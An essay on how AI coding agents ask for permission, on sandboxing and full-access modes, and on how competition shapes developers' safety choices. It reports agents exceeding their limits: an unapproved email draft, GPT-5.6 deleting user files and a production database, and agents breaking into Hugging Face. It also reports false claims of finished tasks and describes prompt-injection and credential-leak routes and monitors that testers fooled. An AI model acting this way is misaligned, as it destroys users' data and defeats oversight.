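Commercial agents do not yet balance convenience and user control well. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that they tended either to interrupt users often or to leave decisions to a model that users could barely inspect. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode used a remote browser for which users could not set any permissions. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval".

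Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems proposed by researchers. These were generally designed to demand little work from users, define their rules precisely or enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three goals. Approval is therefore burdensome partly because nobody has yet built a dependable way to ask for it that requires little effort.

### Three designs and what each gives up

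Anthropic's three main products make different compromises:

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on a developer's machine | Virtual machine on an office worker's computer |
| Delay | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| What the user must judge | No commands | Whether a command is safe | No commands |
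| What a failure could reach | The container | The project folder | The folders the user has shared |
| What the design gives up | Direct access to the user's files, and a lasting workspace | Protection from a careless approval | Live visibility for security software, and some reliability |

The claude.ai container keeps files for only one session, so it suits a single chart or calculation better than a months-long project.

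Claude Code originally let Claude read files freely but asked users before letting it change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic thought this was reasonable because most users were programmers who could read the commands, but it saw approval fatigue within weeks and added a sandbox. The software that enforces the sandbox can make exceptions, so a tired user's approval or a persuasive prompt injection can still get a command to run outside it.

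An approval prompt also can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, an attacker could put a command in the project's settings that would run as soon as a developer opened the project.

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, where no outside component could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude could not help find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside.

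The company also moved locally installed connectors, which link Claude to other programs, out of the virtual machine, because updates to the machine tended to break them and some needed to reach databases on the user's computer. Anthropic judged that moving the loop had little effect on security, since the code that Claude runs is still confined. Moving the connectors weakened security more, because they now run like ordinary software and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

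### Codex without a network

OpenAI went through a similar process in public with the first cloud version of Codex, launched on 16 May 2025. The agent could not reach any website or outside service during a task (OpenAI, *Introducing Codex*, 2025).

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes the harms avoided by running Codex without internet access. Users could not get Codex to attack a website or hack into a system over the internet. Codex could not overload a site by accident or delete data from a remote database. It would not come across malicious instructions while searching the web for documentation, and if it found some in the user's own files, it could not send the user's code out over the internet.

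OpenAI identified four risks for the product and used isolation as one of its defences against three of them: harmful requests, mistakes and prompt injection. Isolation did not help with the fourth, false claims to have finished a task, which OpenAI addressed through training and by showing users a record of the work. Training also helped against prompt injection. The model ignored 98% of the injections in OpenAI's test, so the lack of network access was a second defence in case one succeeded.

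Developers had been asking for Codex to have internet access since its launch, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade*. Some early users struggled because Codex could not install a missing package mid-task, and others found it hard to diagnose faults that involved websites.

On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let users switch on internet access. Codex could then install and upgrade packages as it worked and run tests that needed outside resources (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Access stayed off by default, and users could restrict it to chosen addresses and to requests that only fetch data. Willison thought this approach sensible, but pointed out that OpenAI's ready-made allowlist covered 71 common package sites, any of which might offer a way to leak data.

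OpenAI's new documentation still warned of prompt injection, leaked code and malicious software, much the same risks that the system card had given as reasons for isolation. The change was in who decided whether the benefits were worth the risks. OpenAI's brief announcement gave no reason for the change, and the company may have planned to add access all along, since it had launched Codex as a research preview. The timing does at least fit the requests from users.

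Later in June the internet setting disappeared for some subscribers. In *Codex missing internet access controls*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called the setting a "killer feature" and their only reason for choosing Codex over its rivals. Another said many of their workflows no longer worked. Some suspected a fault in the website, and a thread of complaints cannot show how many customers cared. Still, the complaints suggest that taking access away is harder than never granting it, because people soon build their work around it.

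### Whether a good sandbox removes the conflict

The drawbacks of restriction could be a reason to build better sandboxes instead of loosening them. Anthropic has made this argument, saying a sandbox makes Claude Code both safer and more autonomous.

To contain a hijacked agent, the sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. If it restricts only files, the agent can send out any secrets it can read. Restricting only the network lets the agent escape by altering files elsewhere on the machine. With both limits, an attacker who succeeds in injecting instructions can steal little and has few places to send it.

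Users seem to want this arrangement. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were clear limits, visible actions or a way for users to undo mistakes.

As of May 2026, OpenAI did not give Codex open-ended internet access on its staff's machines. Codex could contact approved addresses, had to ask before contacting unfamiliar ones, and searched stored copies of web pages. This weakens the claim that coding agents need open-ended internet access to be useful.

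A sandbox removes most interruptions and blocks few useful actions when the work is self-contained and predictable, such as reorganising a program or writing tests with the necessary packages already installed. Backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code, can limit the damage an agent does inside the sandbox.

It holds less well when a task is meant to change something outside the sandbox, such as publishing a website or replying to a customer. Someone then has to allow access through the boundary, and each exception brings back either an approval prompt or a risk. Even an approved address can let files out, as Anthropic learned when files left Cowork through the company's own servers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that approval fatigue was real and that automated checks were better than constant questions. He still preferred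 to find a practical way to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

The drawbacks of a sandbox also depend on the alternative. A sandboxed agent saves time compared with one that asks before every step, and is probably safer. But it takes longer to set up than an agent with no limits, and it cannot finish some jobs. Better engineering can reduce these drawbacks, for example by making allowlists easier to write, but it cannot eliminate them for tasks that need broad access to other people's systems.

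## Why users switch the limits off

Codex users can turn off its sandbox. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes default settings that block network access and let the agent read files almost anywhere on the computer but change only those in the project folder. Full access mode removes these limits.

An agent's access therefore depends on both the developer and the user. The developer sets the default and decides whether users can change it, and users who can change it decide whether to keep it. OpenAI lets customers choose full access, but the configuration it published in May 2026 for its own staff permits only a read-only mode and the ordinary sandbox.

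It is hard to distinguish what users want from what developers offer them. Before OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, people using Codex there could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read a file, or turn on full access. Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, writes that they were "forced to choose". Someone who picked full access wanted an agent that could work without constant approvals, but might have been just as happy with a sandbox.

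The missing option was hard to build. Windows has a built-in disposable virtual machine, but home editions lack it, and it would have kept Codex away from the user's real files and tools. OpenAI's first prototype tried to block the network through settings that programs could ignore. The finished version runs Codex's commands under separate Windows accounts, and a firewall cuts one of them off from the internet. Installing this version requires an administrator's permission.

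### Altman's two hours

In January 2026 Sam Altman told an audience of developers that he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer. He kept the resolution for about two hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. He explained that "the agent seems to really do reasonable things."

Altman assumed that other users were doing the same, and this worried him. Agents are so convenient, and fail so rarely, that people may slide into thinking "YOLO and hopefully it'll be okay", even though a failure could be catastrophic. (YOLO, short for "you only live once", is also programmers' slang for running an agent without checks.) Altman feared that society would "sleepwalk" into relying on complex models before anyone had built the security to go with them, and that flaws in a model could go unnoticed for weeks or months.

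This is one person's anecdote, but ignorance can't explain it, since few people were better placed to know what the setting did. Two hours is also far too short to learn anything about rare failures.

In 2025, the programmer Steve Yegge gave an agent access to live cloud systems, and it wiped a database password and locked the network. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Yegge calls running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" and advises it only for people willing to take such risks.

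### How rare failures come to look like safety

An approval prompt interrupts the user every time it appears, but it helps only on the rare occasion when something would have gone wrong. Each uneventful run makes the next prompt seem more like a waste of time, which it usually is. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed permission to go beyond the sandbox, and an automated reviewer refused seven. With manual approval, Codex would have had to stop and wait for the user all 720 times.

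Some frustrated users switch to full access. Others stay in the default mode but write rules that remove most of its limits. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", so almost any Python program the agent wrote could run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session in YOLO mode.

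An example with invented numbers shows why a user's own experience is a poor guide to an agent's safety. Suppose an agent without limits does serious damage in one task out of 100,000, and people give it 10 million tasks a day. Someone who runs 20 tasks a day will wait almost 14 years, on average, for a failure, and has about a 93% chance of going a year without one. The agent will probably look safe to that person, even though it causes an average of 100 failures a day across all its users.

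A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* tasks without a failure, a user can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand such tasks, or 50 days' work for this user, rule out rates above roughly 1 in 330. Showing that the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 tasks without a failure, or 41 years. All the users together complete that many tasks in about 45 minutes, so the developer could estimate the rate quickly if it heard about the failures.

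Turning the prompts off may still be sensible. If a prompt takes eight seconds and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, each prompt costs about 13 cents. If each task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying $10,000 of work, the average loss is ten cents per task. With one prompt per task, the user saves about three cents per task by turning them off, even if the prompts would have caught every failure. But if the agent could destroy a database worth $1 million, the average loss at the same odds is $10 per task, far more than the prompt costs. The decision therefore depends heavily on the most valuable thing the agent could destroy, which users may not work out before they change the setting.

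Users may also misunderstand the setting. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that began in March 2026, one user describes turning on full access so that Codex could work freely inside a project folder. The user expected it to stay there, but it deleted files elsewhere. Another user turned on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. "It was fine initially", the user wrote, but a day later about 240 GB of data was gone. Nobody has confirmed these accounts, but in both, users responded to an ordinary annoyance by granting much more access than the job needed.

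### The file deletions of July 2026

Soon after OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He acknowledged using full access mode, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Days later a software engineer, Bruno Lemos, reported that the same model had deleted an entire production database, the live data behind a working service. Both cases appear in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), which summarises a report by InfoWorld.

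On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions. According to the statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), these most commonly happened in full access mode, with no sandbox and no automated review. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is, and then deleted the real personal folder by mistake.

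The link with full access is plausible because the default sandbox stops Codex from changing files outside the project. But we can't calculate a failure rate from a handful of reports without knowing how many tasks ran in each mode, and some victims may not have reported their losses. Full access also doesn't explain every loss. In the database case, eWeek describes a screenshot in which the agent said it had run destructive tests that cleared the tables, which is a different mistake. In September, a forum user reported that a friend's Documents folder had emptied on the day the friend installed Codex, with the sandbox and approval prompts on. The log showed no command to delete the folder, so the cause is unclear.

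OpenAI's tests before release had already found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the rates were still low (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*). Another weakness of learning from uneventful runs, then, is that the lessons may not apply to the next model. A user who had come to trust GPT-5.5 in full access mode had no obvious reason to revisit the setting when GPT-5.6 arrived.

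Sottiaux called the incidents extremely rare, but said Codex should not behave this way even in full access mode. OpenAI promised to change the instructions it gives the model, add safeguards to the software around it and guide more users towards safer modes. By 20 August, Codex was checking the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). OpenAI had also closed off one way full access could turn on unintentionally, so some people in that mode may not have chosen it.

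### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is better evidence of what people want than the full-access option OpenAI built into Codex, because people sought out OpenClaw and installed it themselves. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began the project as a hobby and first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot. Within weeks it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and millions of visits to its page, according to Briefly's *Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*, a digest of an article in The Next Web. A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure interest better than use.

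People used it to book flights, sort messages and schedule meetings. One enthusiast had it processing bank statements in the first week (pbuilds' *My AI Deleted My Expense Data (It Didn't)*). When asked to tidy up, the agent started a second agent with full permission to change files in the workspace. The second agent audited 49 files, and the list of changes then showed the January expenses as deleted. The user panicked for ten minutes, but the data was safe.

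Some of the dangers are hard for a user to see. *Warning for OpenClaw Users*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes how an agent can leak a user's credentials through a link that nobody opens. The agent writes a link containing the credentials, and messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord may automatically load a preview of it, which sends the credentials to the attacker.

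China restricted OpenClaw after companies and consumers there rushed to try it. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal (Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*, 2026). The industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank also warned about AI in finance (Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*).

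*China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reported that people on Chinese resale sites were offering to uninstall OpenClaw for a fee. Some customers had presumably given the agent free access to their computers without knowing how to remove it.

OpenAI responded to OpenClaw's popularity by hiring Steinberger. Altman announced the hire on 15 February 2026 and said that OpenClaw would remain open source, in a foundation supported by OpenAI (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely", according to a blog post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026).

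That spring OpenAI let users connect Codex to Slack, Google Drive, email and calendars, and promoted the coding agent to people who don't code. In *OpenAI turns Codex into a daily work agent*, Hiner (2026) saw the hire as an early sign of this strategy.

The hire is good evidence that OpenAI expected a large market for personal agents, though the company may also have wanted a talented engineer. It is weaker evidence about the public, because people who install experimental software from GitHub probably accept more risk than most. Steinberger's remark about safety also suggests OpenClaw was not yet fit for most people.

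### Whether developers only supply what users want

A developer could defend full access by saying that people want agents that act without asking permission, understand what they are giving up and bear the risk themselves. OpenAI's language suggests a similar view. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026) describes a sandbox "with limits you control".

Much of the demand for switching the limits off may be demand for fewer interruptions. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a form of automated approval that leaves the sandbox on. With it, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Auto-review soon accounted for most of the text processed by the Codex desktop app within OpenAI. OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and company rules limit their choices, but the result suggests that many people will accept limits that don't keep interrupting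 them.

In OpenAI's tests, auto-review blocked 99.3% of simulated prompt injections aimed at running hostile code or sending data out, but only 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent did something like weaken security settings. Testers also found ways to mislead it, but it still offers far more protection than full access.

Defaults also complicate the defence. Codex defaults to the safe setting, so people who choose full access are acting against OpenAI's advice, which is stronger evidence that they want it. But the developer also determines how annoying the default is and how easy the alternatives are to find. When Michael and Roesner tested Codex in late May and early June 2026, Auto-review was off unless the user enabled it. In Claude Cowork, they found that users could not withdraw a folder permission within a session after granting it. As far as they could tell, the only permanent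 remedies were using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the app. A user who granted access once might therefore appear to want it long after changing their mind.

The claim that users understand the risk is the weakest part of the defence. Users can't learn the rate of rare failures from their own work, while the developer can collect reports from everyone. Publishing failure rates for each mode would help, but Altman's example suggests that information alone wouldn't stop people from taking the convenient option. A developer could also remove full access, as OpenAI's configuration does for its staff. That would frustrate an expert who runs an agent on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it, where full access may be reasonable. As a compromise, the developer could allow full access only inside a disposable environment, but the agent couldn't then work directly on the user's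 own computer.

Users who switch the limits off can put other people at risk. When a programmer gives an agent access to a live database, the customers whose records are in it have no say in whether the limits stay on.

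## How competition changes the decision

A developer that withdrew full access mode might lose users to competitors. When Codex's internet setting disappeared for some subscribers in June 2025, one of them said the setting was their only reason for choosing Codex over its rivals. If enough customers feel that way, a company might connect its agents to the internet even if it would prefer not to.

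### What competitive pressure is

Competitive pressure is the part of a developer's reason for connecting a system to the internet that would disappear if its rivals could not connect theirs. Developers often have other reasons to connect their systems, and these are easy to confuse with competitive pressure.

Companies want profit whether or not they have rivals, so a company with the only chatbot in the world would still add web search if doing so would sell more subscriptions. Connected agents are also useful without customers, since Anthropic's engineers would probably still finish more work with them if no other AI company existed. Rivalry between states is more about military and economic power than sales, so American developers could all agree to slow down and still worry about China.

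People often mention several motives together. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a personal essay in favour of slower AI development, describes the two leading companies as driven by market competition and the need to pay off their debts. Only the first motive depends on rivals, because a monopoly would also have to repay its debts.

### Two firms in two kinds of market

Suppose two firms sell similar agents, and each must decide whether to restrict its agent or connect it to the internet. If both restrict, each earns $50 million. A connected agent attracts customers from a restricted one, but accidents and attacks cost its maker an expected $10 million. If only one firm connects, it takes in $70 million and keeps $60 million after expected losses, while its rival earns $30 million. If both connect, neither wins customers from the other, so each takes in $50 million and keeps $40 million.

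If its rival restricts, a firm can raise its earnings from 50 to 60 by connecting. If its rival connects, the firm can raise them from 30 to 40 by doing the same. Each firm therefore earns more by connecting whatever the other does, but both end up with 40 when they could have had 50 if both had restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

That example assumes a fixed number of customers. But internet access may enlarge the market, because people will pay for agents that book trips or repair websites. Suppose that, after subtracting the same expected losses, a firm earns 80 if it connects alone and 60 if both connect, while a firm that restricts access when the other connects still earns 30.

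| What the firms do | Fixed market | Growing market |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 50 each | 50 each |
| One connects, one restricts | 60 and 30 | 80 and 30 |
| Both connect | 40 each | 60 each |

Both firms still connect their agents in the growing market, but now they gain by it. A single owner of both firms would also connect, since that would earn 120 in total and restricting only 100. In the fixed market, a single owner would restrict, since that would earn 100 and connecting only 80. So competition explains why the firms connect in the fixed market, while in the growing market the extra profit would be enough reason to connect even without competition.

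The two markets call for different remedies. In the fixed market, both firms should welcome a rule that keeps them both restricted. A charge of 11 on each connected firm would also work, because connecting would then always earn less than restricting, so neither firm would pay the charge. In the growing market, both firms would stay connected under the same charge and each would lose 11, while a ban would cost each of them 10. Making connection safer would be better. If better sandboxes cut the expected losses from 10 to 4, each firm would earn 66. These figures include only the firms' own losses, so harm to outsiders could still make connection a net loss for society.

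Even in the fixed market, a firm may connect either to avoid losing customers to its rival or to take the rival's customers. If a law stopped only the rival from connecting, the firm would no longer have to fear losing customers, but it could still earn 60 instead of 50 by taking the rival's. A law that stopped both firms from connecting would remove both motives.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

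The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, the other teams each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster if the team does win, which is ε times its 1/*n* chance of winning. Gain and cost balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and at that level no team wants to change its choice alone. (If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.)

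More competing teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so that the gap in skill between two teams can be up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
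| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about the teams' skill can do harm. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When all the teams know each other's skill, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The winner can therefore be very dangerous when two excellent teams are almost equally skilled.

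Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. When five teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

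The model applies to internet access if connecting an agent early is a way of skimping on precautions, but it fits the agent market only loosely. Armstrong and colleagues modeled a single race with one prize, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell to repeat customers in a market where the runner-up still makes money. Enmity is therefore probably well below 1. The model is better evidence of what raises the danger of a race than of how likely a disaster is.

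### What later work changes

The 2013 model treats safety purely as a delay. That is often wrong for agents, because a sandbox can also save time by removing approval prompts. The model also lets each team choose only once, while *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds. Safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff in each round, and developers who skip them also move faster. In this later model, only the developers who take risks are harmed by them, which makes caution more attractive than it would be if others shared the damage.

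Enmity also depends on how the winner uses the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model and points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, for example because a disaster would damage the wider economy. A promise to share exceptional profits would make losing even less bad.

Newer models suggest a different policy on information from the older one, though their findings are compatible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Knowing a rival's strength can encourage a team to take risks when nothing restrains the race, but firms that are trying to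 slow down together need to see whether the others are holding back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also attributes only part of the haste to competition. It traces the rest to discounting, which means valuing money now above money later, and to harm that falls on others. A firm without rivals could still be impatient and careless with other people's safety, so removing competition would not guarantee caution.

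*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. This agrees with the 2013 model, in which weaker teams cut more corners. The experiment supports the mechanism but can't measure its strength in the AI industry, because company executives, unlike players in a simplified game, have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

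### The order of launches

Within about three months, three competitors presented agents that could operate a browser or a whole computer. Anthropic opened its computer use feature to the public in October 2024, Google showed a browsing agent called Project Mariner to a group of testers that December, and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025.

The timing is only weak evidence of a race. Companies usually need more than a few weeks to build and test such a product, so OpenAI had almost certainly started on Operator before Anthropic's launch. The companies' models may simply have become good enough at around the same time. Competition could still have brought a release date forward.

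OpenAI's first steps are easier to explain by usefulness than by competition. It let WebGPT search the live web in 2021, about a year before it released ChatGPT, so it had no chatbot subscribers to lose. Anthropic's early move into computer use is also hard to explain by fear of rivals alone. It launched first, so it was not catching up with a rival's product, though it may have expected one soon.

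The case that competition influenced the decision is stronger for Codex, because at least one customer had chosen it over its rivals solely for its internet access. But OpenAI gave no reason when it added internet access 18 days after launch, so competitive pressure is still an inference.

With personal agents, an outsider helped start the rush. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator within months of the agent's appearance, and by the end of 2026 Meta had Muse and OpenAI had dots. These moves suggest that OpenAI didn't want to leave the market to others, but demand alone would have been a good reason to enter it.

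Always-on agents may also make being early more valuable. A person can switch search engines in seconds, but replacing an agent that already has their email, calendar and preferences takes more effort and means trusting a second company with the same accounts. Developers therefore have a reason to win users before rivals do, even if the safeguards need more work. Still, Meta entered with Muse well after Anthropic and OpenAI released their first computer-using agents, and OpenAI evidently did not think Meta was too late to matter.

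### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies provide more direct evidence, because they state how a company would respond to a rival's behaviour. These policies mainly concern catastrophes, not deleted files or leaked passwords. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policies therefore affect internet access only indirectly, by governing the capable models that agents run on.

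OpenAI added a clause about competitors in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
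- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). An imaginary ten-point scale of safeguards illustrates the concern. If OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a dangerous system at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The other conditions might prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower standards across the industry.

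The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the option of responding to competitors, but not that it has used that option, and some later changes strengthened its safeguards. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. That is a heavy burden for a company competing with others, and OpenAI accepted it without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

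Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, linked safeguards to what a model could do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The company replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026, and now separates what it plans to do whatever other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

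Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new structure. Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest requirements could be very hard or even impossible for a company to meet alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

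Competition is only part of this explanation. A company without rivals would still face uncertain tests and security that nobody knows how to build. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the competitive argument more directly, describing a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

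Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore responding to a forecast, and it reported that it had been able to introduce its existing safeguards alone without excessive burden. The forecast may be correct, and changing a promise before a crisis has advantages over changing it during one. But the change doesn't prove that rivals had already made caution impractical.

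The replacement includes commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to models that could take over the work of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their protections.
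- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost that Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's commitments to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. The 2013 model predicts the most danger in this same situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it would use its own judgement at the time.

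*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI blogger thezvi, describes outside observers who concluded that Anthropic had broken its word and that other laboratories' safety promises now deserved little trust. If they are right, the change does harm beyond Anthropic. In the fixed market, a firm will restrict its agent only if it believes its rival will do the same, and broken promises make this harder to believe.

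### The argument from China

In a July 2026 post quoted by Willison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about authoritarian governments building AI models "more powerful than those built by the US". In an essay on policy, he described AI models as tools that matter to national strategy. Other American laboratories and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

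The fear has some basis. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came close that summer to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. A pact between American companies would not bind Kimi K3's developers.

A national security argument can also benefit the company making it. Amodei, who did not support a ban on Chinese open models, acknowledged that one would shield Anthropic from competition but said this had never been the goal. Outsiders can't observe motives, so they can only check whether the argument fits the decision. A country that wants to stay ahead in AI research has a reason to let its laboratories give agents broad internal access, but much less reason to care whether a shopping agent can buy groceries without confirmation. Executives'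 remarks about China mostly concern the speed of frontier development, so they do little to justify loose settings in a consumer product.

China's restrictions on OpenClaw also complicate the argument, because they show that a rival state doesn't always give agents more freedom. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would encourage secrecy, leave less time to solve the technical problems and make the United States and China less able to cooperate on safety research. If so, each government's fear of the other would help create the danger it gives as a reason to hurry.

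### Attempts to slow down together

If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they should want an agreement that binds everyone. In 2026 many of them said that they did.

On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Lawfare). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

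The Pacing the Frontier letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures from staff at leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

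*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an open letter requesting tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi praised this distinction for helping to attract signatures. The distinction also made the letter easy to sign, since no company had to give anything up. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

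Any agreement between competitors raises a legal problem. In the fixed market, the two firms' combined earnings rise from 80 to 100 if both agree to restrict their agents. An outsider would see two competitors agreeing to sell a less capable product and making more money, as a cartel does. In March, Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that laboratories wanted to cooperate on safety but feared antitrust liability, and that policymakers already had the means to reassure them.

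On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them through a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Altman added that companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

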